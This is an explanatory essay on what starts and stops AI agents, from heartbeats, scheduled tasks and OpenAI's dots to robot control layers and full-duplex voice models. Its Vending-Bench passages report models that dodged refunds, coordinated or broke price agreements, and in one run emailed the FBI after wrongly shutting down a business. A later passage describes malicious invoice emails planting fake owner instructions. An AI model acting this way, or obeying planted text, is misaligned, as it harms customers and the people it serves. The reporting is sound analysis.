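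Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that a loop can improve behavior. After a conversation with a copy of itself, every model with room for improvement refused or safely answered more of the harmful requests, though the gain for GPT-4.1 nano was marginal. The spiritual content may have contributed little to the improvement, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer. Together with the toxic tweets, this suggests that looping a model has no fixed effect on its safety. The effect depends largely on what the feedback rewards and on the model's existing tendencies.

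A model can also run without a partner. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory, a way to message a human operator, and a loop that turned each cycle's final output into the next cycle's input. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider told each model in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

In seven of the 18 runs the agent produced projects, in four it experimented on itself, and in seven it philosophized about its own nature. In one run, OpenAI's o3 chose to study ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It wrote a program to test the algorithm but had no way to run it, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep itself running after the session.

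### Long unattended runs

Conversations and free exploration have no standard of success, so they cannot show whether a looped model stays competent. *Vending-Bench* was an early test of whether it does. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In that run, the model tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived, and when that failed, it announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model wrote an email to the FBI reporting a cybercrime.

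After the model tried to close its business, the harness still told it to continue its mission whenever it replied without using a tool, and the replies became steadily more bizarre. The same instruction sometimes helped. In one run, Gemini had declared its business a failure but eventually reread an old email, found that its goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

Sales probably stopped because the early mistake stayed in the history and later calls built on it. A person could have recovered by checking the stock again in the afternoon. Limited memory is a weaker explanation. The harness sent only the most recent part of the history with each call, but across nine models, the day when sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day when the memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

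Newer models rarely have this difficulty, and the concern is now how they make money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the year-long test reliably, but it avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in a later contest between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

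A long run gives a model many more chances to gain by cheating, but these results don't show that looping made the models dishonest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the dishonesty to training that rewards bad behavior, and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it, while Claude Fable 5 behaved worse again.

An agent can also stay coherent for months and still manage badly. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put one agent in charge of 20 machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. They tested five models, including recent ones from several leading developers, and four did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for ordering stock.

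### Does the loop add initiative or only repetition?

A skeptic can point out that the agent loop is a "repeat" statement. If we replaced the model with a program that always outputs "check the mailbox", the loop would run for just as long and show no initiative. Szeider's agents chose their own subjects, but they were following an instruction in his prompt, "you must proactively choose what to explore". When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee in some runs, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, with nothing forcing it to act.

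The skeptic is right about the loop itself, but a model running in one can do more than propose a plan, which it could do in a single call. It can also try the plan, see what happens and change course, as the tethered fly did when it learned to avoid the heat. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out without being told that sales rose on weekends and used this in its orders, which a loop that only repeated "check the mailbox" could not have done. This fits Wooldridge's account of proactiveness, which includes recognizing opportunities.

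The experiments help separate the loop's effects from the model's. Szeider ran different models in the same loop. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, so the direction came largely from the model. Anthropic used one model, Claude Opus 4, and changed whether the loop let it stop. It stopped after about seven turns when it could and continued for 30 when it couldn't, so most of the persistence came from the loop. An agent that works all night may therefore have no tendency of its own to keep going, but what it does with the time can reveal a good deal about the model.

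A run that begins with a typed request is human-initiated, however long it lasts. The person has set the purpose, so the agent mostly chooses the means. Szeider's experiment is the extreme case, where a person started every run but the instruction to "do what you want" let o3 choose the activity. It chose ant colonies, though poetry or chess would have fitted the instruction equally well.

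## What starts an AI agent when nobody types a prompt?

A person started every run in Szeider's experiment, but many commercial assistants now also run while their users are asleep or busy. A schedule can start a job at a fixed time, such as paying invoices at 7:00. A *heartbeat* wakes the agent at regular intervals to check whether there is anything to do. An outside event, such as a new email, a code change or a request from a website, can also start a run. The agent can also set a timer during one run to start the next.

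A fixed schedule and a heartbeat both rely on a clock, but a heartbeat leaves the model to decide what to do. The invoice assistant's 7:00 run has a set task, whereas at a heartbeat the assistant checks whether anything needs doing, and what it does next depends on its notes, its standing instructions and what it finds in the mailbox.

### What clocks and events cost

In his textbook *Real-Time Systems* (2011), the computer engineer Hermann Kopetz divides control systems into event-triggered and time-triggered ones, and uses an elevator as an example. In the event-triggered version, pressing a call button interrupts the computer at once. In the time-triggered version, a small local memory stores the press until the computer next reads all the buttons, which it does at fixed intervals, such as once a second.

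If a system checks for events at intervals of T and events arrive at random, an event waits T/2 on average and T at most. Suppose the firm normally receives five invoices a day, but one day a fault in a supplier's software sends it 2,000 emails.

| Arrangement | Average wait for a check | Longest wait for a check | Runs on a normal day | Runs on the bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily at 7:00 | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 | 1 |
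| Every hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 24 | 24 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 48 | 48 |
| On arrival | None | None | 5 | 2,000 |

On a normal day, at least 43 of the 48 heartbeats find no new invoice, but these checks still use computing resources. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a completed check can use part of a user's allowance even when it posts no update, because the model has still done some processing.

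An agent that starts whenever an email arrives runs only a few times on a normal day, but 2,000 times on a day when a fault sends 2,000 emails. If each run takes three minutes and the firm allows only one at a time, those runs take 100 hours, so a genuine invoice at the end of the queue waits more than four days. The scheduled 7:00 run would also have 2,000 emails to read, but it would see them together and could treat them as one fault. Kopetz favored time-triggered designs for safety-critical machinery partly because of such bursts. One failure in a plant can set off many alarms, but the load on a time-triggered computer stays the same.

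Schedules also make failures easier to notice. If a report is due every hour, a missing one means that something has failed. But an assistant triggered by incoming invoices looks the same when it has lost its connection to the mailbox as when no invoices have arrived. When an event-triggered ChatGPT task stops responding, OpenAI advises users to check for a pause, a pending approval or a lapsed connection, but users first have to notice that the task has stopped.

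A scheduled AI agent gets only part of the predictability that Kopetz wanted. His designs require engineers to know the longest time each task can take, so that the task always finishes before its next turn. Nobody knows that limit for an agent loop unless the harness cuts the loop off. If each cycle takes two minutes and has a 2% chance of being the last, 55% of hourly runs will still be going when the next one is due.

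### Inside an always-on agent

An always-on agent "is not actually 'always on'", as Anthropic explains in its guide to building them. It spends most of its time asleep, and nothing calls the model while it sleeps. Anthropic describes five components that developers build around the agent loop: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox for work that should reach the user. In the invoice assistant, they would work together like this:

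1. An invoice lands in the mailbox at 9:14, and the mail service sends a short notice to a web address that the firm has set up. (Programmers call such a notice a *webhook*.)
2. A small program at that address, the *handler*, adds the event to a durable list, usually a database table. It doesn't call the model.
3. A background program, the *worker*, takes the event from the list and opens a *session*, which is the transcript of messages and tool requests for the work.
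4. The agent loop runs until the assistant has paid the invoice and written a note for the clerk.
5. The harness saves what later runs will need, including the new entry in the list of paid invoices.
6. The worker marks the event as done, and the agent sleeps until the next one.

Scheduled tasks also go through the inbox. When the assistant's alarm goes off on Wednesday afternoon, the timer adds an event to the inbox, and the worker handles it as it would an email.

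If two events arrive together, an inbox holds the second until the worker has handled the first. An event that the worker hasn't finished is still in the inbox after a restart, and the inbox can also discard duplicates. Letting the mail service call the agent directly would be simpler, but Anthropic warns that two events arriving together could then start competing runs, and that a crash could lose an event.

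But discarding duplicate events doesn't prevent duplicate payments. When the supplier resends invoice 1047 as a reminder, the new email counts as a new event, so the firm still needs the list of paid invoices.

An inbox also makes events wait their turn instead of starting runs that could collide. Suppose an average run takes five minutes, so a single worker can complete 12 an hour. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and random run lengths gives an average wait of 25 minutes if 10 events arrive each hour, and 55 minutes if 11 do. A second worker would shorten the wait, but the two could then collide unless they lock whatever they are working on.

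### Tasks, heartbeats and alarms in current products

ChatGPT users can set a task to start at a certain time or when an event occurs. Paying users can repeat a task up to once an hour, and free users up to once a day. Event-triggered tasks, available only on some paid plans, can start when a message reaches Gmail, when someone posts in a chosen Slack channel, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). The user describes the event and the action, then reviews the trigger, condition and prompt before relying on the task.

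When a user asks to be told about an event, the agent may check for it on a schedule rather than start when it happens. In an example on OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT turns "Let me know when my package is delivered" into an hourly check of the user's Gmail, so the notice can come up to an hour after the delivery email. CMOtech, a trade news site, also describes ChatGPT's monitoring tasks as periodic checks, which can keep information from earlier runs and stop when an end condition is met.

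OpenAI limits event-triggered tasks to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. At that rate, the 2,000 faulty emails would take about 67 hours to process if each had its own run, but ChatGPT may group several events into one run. Grouping makes the system respond somewhat more slowly but keeps its load steadier, which makes it more like a time-triggered system.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, did much to popularize the heartbeat. Peter Steinberger first released it in late 2025 under another name. By default in early 2026, its harness called the model every 30 minutes and told it to read a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgment, which the harness discarded, so the user heard only about heartbeats that had found something. The agent could also edit the checklist, and so influence what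 its later runs would be about even though a setting fixed their timing. (Researchers have looked for such regular rhythms in the times at which agents post online.)

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model can schedule prompts for itself. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a tool called CronCreate, named after the Unix scheduler "cron", schedules a prompt to run once or repeatedly within the current session. Other tools list and cancel these prompts. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for the user's permission before it edits files or runs most commands, but not before it schedules a prompt.

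That is reasonable if an alarm only starts a run whose edits still need permission. But Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier decides most permission requests instead of the user. The model could then choose when a run starts and the classifier could approve its actions, with no person involved in either decision. If the user asked for a check every ten minutes, though, the user chose the timing and the model only entered it, so those runs aren't self-initiated.

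An agent that depends entirely on its own alarms can stop running by accident. If it fails to set the next alarm in one run out of 100, it will stop after 100 runs on average. An infrequent heartbeat would wake it again.

Cost has affected how many people can have agents like these. Anthropic attributes their recent resurgence partly to models with better judgment and partly to falling prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, each solved task cost 78% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and ordinary work became about 40% cheaper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the company first limited its always-on agents to Pro subscribers partly because the agents need so much computing. Two months later, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan, crediting efficiency gains.

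### What dots may do unasked

OpenAI calls these agents *dots*. Each dot has its own cloud computer and works through the apps that its user connects. The user sets goals for it and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A dot pursues those goals between conversations and also looks for other ways to help. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks whether the store matches prices and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

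OpenAI restricts this unrequested work more tightly than work on the user's goals. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, explains that when a user isn't working with a dot, it looks for ways to help by reading the connected apps with read-only tools. OpenAI calls this "proactive research". Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports the same limit from OpenAI's help pages. A dot therefore can't fix a problem it discovers this way without being asked. Reynar describes an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

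The permissions here depend on who asked for the work, not just on whether a person started the run. A scheduled ChatGPT task also starts with nobody present, but it can send messages or change data if its permissions allow, because its user requested the task. Under the same rule, the firm's invoice assistant could pay matching invoices at 7:00 on the owner's standing instruction. If the assistant detected a price increase on its own, it could compare suppliers and report to the owner, but it couldn't place an order.

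OpenAI uses a different rule for Sites, the web pages and small apps that people build in ChatGPT. In company workspaces, a visitor can let a Site read data from the visitor's own connected apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), that access lasts only while the visitor is using the Site, and background scheduled tasks can't reuse it.

The rule for dots is harder to apply when the user's goals are vague. If the goal is "keep my costs down", almost any useful action could count as something the user asked for, so the user's other settings matter more. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "Custom Rules", where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

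Read-only access also doesn't guarantee privacy. ChatGPT can use information from connected apps when it searches the web, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. If dots do this during proactive research, a search could reveal something from a user's email even though the dot only read the email.

### Who can start a run, and who can stop it?

| Trigger | Who picks the time | Who picks the content | Who else can set it off | How to stop it |
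|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Usually the user | Usually the user | Anyone who can edit the task | Pause or delete the task |
| Heartbeat | Whoever sets the interval | The model, from its checklist and what it finds | Nobody, but others can leave things for it to find | Switch off the heartbeat |
| Outside event | Whoever causes the event | The user's instruction and the sender's message | Anyone who can cause a matching event | Delete the task or disconnect the app |
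| Own wake-up | The model | The model, within its instructions | Anyone whose messages influence the model's plans | Cancel the timer and stop the agent from setting another |

Users don't always set up scheduled tasks themselves. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update, which users have to pause or delete if they don't want it. OpenAI launched Dots in September with enterprise access switched off, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but since November 18 they have been on for eligible enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opts out.

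Event triggers let outsiders start runs. A supplier who emails an invoice may not know that an AI system will read it, but the email starts the assistant and becomes part of what the model reads. A malicious sender could include text written to look like the owner's instructions. The model might follow it, and the assistant could act before anyone noticed.

Users can reduce this risk by limiting who can start a run and what the run can do. A Gmail task can filter by sender or subject, and a Slack task covers only the channels where the user has added ChatGPT. OpenAI also limited the risk when it introduced texting with dots in October, by allowing each dot to exchange texts only with its own user, but a dot that reads its user's email still reads text written by other people.

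An event-triggered task can use only the connected account and the information that its existing permissions allow, and it pauses if an action needs approval. If the invoice assistant needed approval before paying any new supplier, a fake invoice could start a run but couldn't by itself cause a payment. OpenAI's hourly limit covers all of a user's event-triggered tasks together, so even harmless messages in a busy Slack channel could use up runs that the invoice task needs.

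### Instructions that go out of date

A standing instruction keeps authorizing runs until someone changes it, whereas a clerk who asks for each payment can stop asking when circumstances change. For example, an owner who told an AI assistant to pay every matching invoice may later begin a dispute with one supplier and forget that the instruction covers that supplier too.

An assistant can use Horvitz's rule to decide when to check again. With the values used earlier, it should pay without asking only if the probability that someone wants the payment is above about 0.86. Suppose this probability starts at nearly 1 and falls by 2% each month because the firm's plans may have changed. It drops below 0.86 in the eighth month, and from then on the assistant should ask. A brief confirmation from the owner would raise the probability again. The 2% is illustrative, but with any steady decline, standing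 instructions should eventually expire or need renewal.

Current products have some safeguards against acting on old instructions. ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks automatically, but a task that runs every day on an outdated instruction doesn't look inactive. OpenClaw's default heartbeat instruction in early 2026 included a rule against reviving old tasks from earlier chats. For trades and similar transactions through ChatGPT plugins, OpenAI requires the user to confirm each transaction separately, so a standing instruction isn't enough, whatever permissions the app already has.

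Copying makes outdated instructions harder to correct. A ChatGPT user can share a task as a link that other people use to create their own copies. Correcting a mistake in the original doesn't automatically update the link, and deleting the link doesn't delete the copies. OpenAI offers companies team tasks, which reduce this problem by letting several people maintain one set of instructions. This also helps when the person who wrote the instructions leaves.

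Sometimes news that should change an instruction reaches the wrong agent. Reynar imagines a software vendor emailing an office manager that a subscription will renew on November 1 instead of December 1. The manager's dot may alert the manager, but the operations lead, who planned to cancel some licenses before December 1, is not told. Reynar's company sells a product for this problem, but the problem arises because each personal dot reads only the apps that its own user has connected.

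### Runs that collide

Even with good instructions, overlapping runs can pay the same invoice twice. A single inbox with one worker prevents the overlap only if every trigger goes through it. If the clerk's typed requests call the agent directly, a run the clerk starts can still overlap with an automatic one.

Waiting for approval can cause another kind of collision. Suppose the assistant prepares a payment at 2:00 on Tuesday morning and pauses for the owner's approval. The clerk finds the invoice at 10:00 and pays it through the bank's website. At 11:00 the owner approves the assistant's request, which was correct when the assistant made it, and the firm pays twice. To prevent this, the harness has to check the bank's records after the approval, just before it sends the money.

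## Does the idea of a call apply to robots and streaming models?

The invoice assistant can wait nine hours for the owner's approval with no harm except the risk of a duplicate payment, but a robot carrying a tray of glasses can't pause like that. Many times a second, its software reads the sensors, computes what the motors should do and sends the commands, a cycle engineers call a *control loop*. Gravity determines how quickly the software must respond, which makes a robot reactive even in Berry's narrow sense.

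### A slow planner and a fast controller

Large AI models are too slow to control a robot's joints directly. One pass through a robot model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors in the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Developers therefore split the work between layers that run at different speeds.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three such layers in a humanoid robot from early 2026. The slowest layer interprets the scene and any spoken request, and sets goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. In the first version, described in Figure's *Helix* (2025), this layer ran 7 to 9 times a second. The middle layer uses input from the cameras and touch sensors to set target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest layer keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors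 1,000 times a second.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google system in which a large model in a data center responds in under 160 milliseconds and a smaller one on the robot turns the response into movements. Going from camera input to movement takes about 250 milliseconds, but the robot still gets 50 commands a second because each pass produces a *chunk* of several consecutive movements.

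The drawback of chunks is that the robot acts on old information. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that needs 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk for a robot that takes a new command every 20 milliseconds. The observation is 100 milliseconds old at the first command, 120 at the second, and more than half a second old by the 25th. If someone bumps the arm in the middle of a chunk, only the motor controllers respond, and they push the arm back toward the commanded position even if that is the wrong response.

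With chunks, a robot's controller can also request a movement without running the model. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the controller calls a function for the next movement at every time step. The function normally returns a movement that the model has already computed, so most of these calls don't run the model. Meanwhile, a loop in the background works on the next chunk.

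*React When You Need To* (2026) proposes running the model sooner when the scene has changed and less often when it hasn't. This is Kopetz's event-triggered design applied to a robot. Something still has to keep comparing the current scene with the earlier one, as LookOut had to keep reading mail.

A robot's planner can look much like an ordinary agent loop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google planner that uses the model controlling the robot's body as a tool, as the invoice assistant uses the bank. But the planner processes live video and works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the previous one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that it can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

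### Silence as an output

Voice assistants also have to keep pace with a conversation. Earlier ones took turns with the user. A small program called a turn detector listened for the user to stop talking, and the large model started work only then. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the assistant cuts the user off if the detector triggers too soon and seems sluggish if it triggers too late.

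The turn detector was a trigger, in the sense used for the invoice assistant. A *full-duplex* model, which can listen and speak at the same time, doesn't use a turn detector. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handled the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams, with no marked turns. *WavChat* (2024) reports that Moshi's delay was 200 milliseconds in practice, compared with about 230 in human conversation. By July 2026, ChatGPT's voice feature worked on the same principle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

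*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a small system that makes this easy to see. Every 80 milliseconds, the model receives the latest slice of the user's speech and must output exactly one token, the unit in which a language model writes. While the assistant is silent, ordinary code allows only two tokens, one that means "stay silent" and one that means "start talking". Once it is talking, the model can output the next piece of a word, a pause of a certain length, or a token that gives the floor back to the user. The model's output, rather than the harness, now determines when the assistant speaks.

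Chen and colleagues adapted an existing model that talks only in turns. They left its 30 billion parameters unchanged and added about 97 million new ones, about 0.3% of the original model's size, in roughly 30 hours of computing on a single processor. If so small an addition can make a turn-based model run continuously, waiting for a turn was never a fundamental property of the model.

Such a system has to keep computing while nobody speaks. If it stopped, Chen and colleagues point out, it would go back to taking turns and the user could no longer interrupt it. This uses a lot of processor time on silence. *ReFrame* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in routine use the assistant is silent for up to 84% of the time slices, or frames. Its method cuts processor time by 19–31% across five models, partly by computing several silent frames in one batch when both sides have gone quiet.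 The software computes these frames before the matching slices of the user's audio arrive, and discards the remaining ones if the user starts talking. A response can therefore exist before the input it responds to, which makes it hard to describe as the answer to a call.

A model can be computing even when its output is silent. *The Silent Thought* (2026) treats the repeated silence tokens as a waste of listening time and proposes using that time for hidden reasoning. The forum participant who defined a tool as something that "defaults to doing nothing" probably had a machine at rest in mind, but a full-duplex model keeps running even if it says nothing for most of a conversation.

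### Speaking first

In May 2026, Thinking Machines introduced a model that takes in sound and video in 200-millisecond slices and can speak in response to what it sees. The company's *Interaction Models* explains why with the example of a user who asks an assistant to count push-ups. A turn-based assistant might reply "Sure thing!" and then say nothing more, because it is waiting for the user to speak and the user is busy exercising.

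Developers now train video models directly to choose between staying silent and responding. The model in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) outputs either silence or a response after every video frame. Some of its training examples are standing instructions that it must carry out exactly once, when their condition is met. *EvoStreaming* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses an older method, a heartbeat that prompts the model every second to decide whether it is time to respond.

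Counting push-ups is still a delayed response to a request. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beyond Answering* by training a video model, AURA 2.0, to start conversations nobody had asked for, for example by pointing out a detail or giving a warning. In the record of a session, both cases show the model beginning to talk when the user has said nothing new, but the push-up count answers an earlier request that is still open.

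By the earlier test for self-initiated runs, the push-up counter chooses when to speak to serve a purpose the user set. AURA 2.0 also chooses the subject, within the limits set by its developers' training examples. Neither is a self-initiated run, because a person started the session. Within the session, though, the video model takes more initiative than the invoice assistant does when it starts itself on Wednesday.

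Even AURA 2.0 rarely speaks. Silence was the correct output in about 95–97% of its training decisions, so a model that never spoke would have been right almost every time but would have been useless. Li and colleagues had to adjust the training to give more weight to the few moments when the model should speak. Horvitz's threshold also applies here, but the software has to apply it correctly at every step. At 12.5 steps a second, a model that speaks when it should stay silent once in every 10,000 steps will do so between four and five times an hour.

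Sometimes a model speaks when nothing has prompted it to. Nishi (2026), in *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, asked Moshi and a later version of it, PersonaPlex, for a joke, let each finish answering, and then fed it five minutes of digital silence. In 40 trials per model, Moshi started talking again in 30% and PersonaPlex in 27.5%.

This is close to the experiment with flies in a blank drum, and the result is similar. Nishi found that the probability of speech was below one in a billion just before each of the 23 false starts, and at least 96% in the next frame. The false starts therefore did not come from a small, constant chance of speaking, although a chance of about 1 in 10,500 per frame would have been enough to produce Moshi's 30%. The models received their own earlier outputs as input, and that history had made speech nearly certain. A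 full-duplex model runs continuously during a session, so what happens inside it can affect when it acts.

This doesn't really count as initiative, since nothing suggests that the timing served any purpose. Nishi's remedy tests whether an utterance is a response to the user. When the model is about to speak, the software checks what it would have said if the user's last words had been muted. If muting them makes little difference, the software treats the utterance as unprompted and blocks it. In trials with faint microphone noise, this stopped the false starts and kept nearly all the real answers. The test has trouble with standing instructions. If a user says "speak in ten seconds" and then goes on talking, muting the latest words changes nothing, and the software may block a reply that the user asked for.

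### Is every frame a call?

The idea of a call formally applies to robots and streaming models, because the model computes one output for each frame and then stops until the next. In Thinking Machines' system, each call is an actual request, in which the user's device sends a 200-millisecond slice of input. The server keeps the earlier slices in memory, so each request advances the model one step from its stored state. A humanoid robot and a voice assistant can therefore both count as call-only systems, provided that the clock and the sensors are treated as outside the system.

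No person decides on any of these calls, however. (JoyAI-VL-Interaction, in the first row, is another video model that Li and colleagues describe.)

| System | What each step settles | Time per step | Steps in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | Stay silent, respond or hand work on | 1 second | 3,600 |
| Thinking Machines' model | The next slice of speech or silence | 200 ms | 18,000 |
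| Moshi | The next slice of speech or silence | 80 ms | 45,000 |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | The next movement | 20 ms | 180,000 |
| Helix 02, middle layer | Target positions for all joints | 5 ms | 720,000 |
| Helix 02, balance layer | Motor commands | 1 ms | 3,600,000 |

If a person took one second to approve each output of Helix 02's middle layer, approving an hour of movement would take 200 hours, and the robot would fall over before the second approval. The person also could hardly tell from one set of joint positions, 5 milliseconds after the last, whether the robot was putting away a plate or about to drop it.

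Engineers who run these systems have largely stopped thinking in terms of requests. Uberti and Malkani report that when OpenAI tested its voice model on real traffic, engineers shifted from asking how many requests a processor could handle to asking how many open sessions the system could sustain with every frame on time. Other parts of ChatGPT, including some of its safety systems, still need conversations divided into separate messages. A server therefore reconstructs the transcript's turns afterward by working out who had the turn to speak and when, and it may revise the latest message as more speech comes in.

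### Why stopping is an action

For the invoice assistant, and for most agents in a data center, doing nothing between calls is usually harmless. It isn't harmless for a car at 30 meters per second, which is about 67 miles an hour. With brakes that slow it by 6 meters per second every second, the distance it needs to stop is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 meters

Stopping takes five seconds, and the car has to steer throughout. A delay of 250 milliseconds before the brakes engage adds 7.5 meters to the stopping distance. If the computer stopped sending commands, the car would roll about 150 meters in those five seconds, regardless of bends or traffic ahead.

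Engineers therefore have to choose a *safe state* in advance, which is the condition a machine should end up in when its software or its operator fails. For a heater, the safe state is off. A robot arm can often freeze, but if it has pinned someone against a wall, freezing keeps the pressure on them. A humanoid robot falls if its power is cut, so its balance layer has to keep running even when it stands still. An airplane in flight has no safe state until it lands.

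The machine also needs a way to detect the failure. A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that working software keeps resetting. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero, and a separate circuit restarts the computer or moves the machine toward its safe state. Suppose a car's controller should reset the watchdog every 5 milliseconds and the countdown lasts 20. The controller must miss four resets before the watchdog reacts, and by then a car at highway speed has traveled 60 centimeters. A shorter countdown would react sooner but would also trip on harmless delays. A watchdog detects only missed resets, so it won't react to a controller that sends disastrous commands but keeps resetting it on time.

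A *dead-man's switch* monitors the person instead. A train driver keeps a pedal pressed, and the brakes go on if the driver collapses and releases it. Because a slumped driver's foot might stay on the pedal, many trains also require the driver to respond to a light or buzzer every so often.

*From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a simple device related to these on a four-legged robot with an arm. The model is too slow to steer the legs continuously, so even when the robot is standing still, a small program sends the body a command 50 times a second to hold its posture and, between outputs from the model, to walk at zero speed. The arm instead receives a chunk of ten movements spread over two seconds. If the model crashed, the legs would presumably stop almost at once, while the arm might keep moving for up to two seconds.

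Newer robots have more layers of protection. Hansen and Xu report that Google's planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume by itself once the area is clear. But when asked to find the exact moment of an event in a video, the planner was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which is a long time next to a moving arm. In a model card for a smaller robot model, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends layers of safety around the model, including a reasoning model to judge what a command would mean. Robots will need such protection for some time. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's latest model finished 56% of its household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. A failed attempt at folding towels is rarely dangerous, but the robot still needs a way to end it.

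A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it must reach a safe state by itself, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. It usually slows down and stops, out of traffic if possible. Losing the network connection doesn't by itself make the car stop steering, because the driving computer is on board. Remote staff typically give advice, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, while the car does the driving.

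Both parts of this arrangement have failed in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safer choice, but here it made her injuries worse. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars could treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them first asked remote staff for confirmation. Asking a person works well for rare problems, but the power cut affected many cars at once. So many requests came in that answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the jams.

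### What a person starts

In one four-minute demonstration, a Helix 02 robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, carrying out 61 separate actions without human help. At the stated rates, that took about 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 rounds of motor commands. A person can start such a task, just as a passenger can order a ride or a user can open a voice session. In each case, the person starts a period of operation, and the machine's software determines every action within it.

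The call-only criterion is still somewhat useful in this weaker form. A robot that moves only during periods that people start won't begin moving around a kitchen on its own at night. But the criterion no longer limits what the robot does once a period has begun. People who want to control that have to set conditions beforehand, such as how long the robot may operate, where it may go, how fast it may move and what must make it stop. These conditions work like a standing instruction, except that the robot may act on them hundreds of times before anyone could object.

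The dead-man's switch comes closest to restoring what people wanted from a machine that runs only when called. A train fitted with one keeps moving only while the driver holds down a pedal. The driver doesn't approve each turn of the wheels, but has to renew permission constantly. A household robot could similarly require someone to hold a button or reset a timer every ten minutes, though a person who resets a timer out of habit pays little more attention than a driver resting a foot on a pedal.

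## Who started it when AI systems call each other?

A clerk who types one request to an invoice assistant may set several other AI systems to work, some of them at another firm, and never hear about most of what they do. A person who holds down a robot's button at least knows which machine will move.

The simplest way for one run to start another is through a *subagent*. The model requests one, and the harness opens a second run with an empty history and a narrower task, such as searching the delivery records. The subagent then returns its result for the first run to use. An agent can also send a message to an agent that someone else operates, either by email or through a dedicated protocol such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. An agent that follows this protocol publishes a "card" listing what it can do and where other agents can send it tasks.

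A run can also start another without calling it directly, when a program reacts to a file or post the first run left. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes agents that leave text in shared files and on platforms, where other agents read it and use it in their own loops. One such platform, the social network Moltbook, collected 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments in its first twelve days. A post starts a new run only if its arrival triggers the agent that reads it, not if the agent finds it during a scheduled heartbeat.

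### Ten runs about five missing boxes

Suppose a supplier bills the firm $2,300 for 50 boxes, but only 45 arrived. The clerk types "query invoice 1063" and goes to lunch. Both firms have assistants that start whenever an email arrives. Each run below is indented under the run that started it.

```
1  Firm: query the invoice              <- the clerk's request
   2  Firm's subagent: count the boxes delivered
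   3  Supplier: ask for proof
      4  Supplier's subagent: find the dispatch record
      5  Firm: send the signed delivery note
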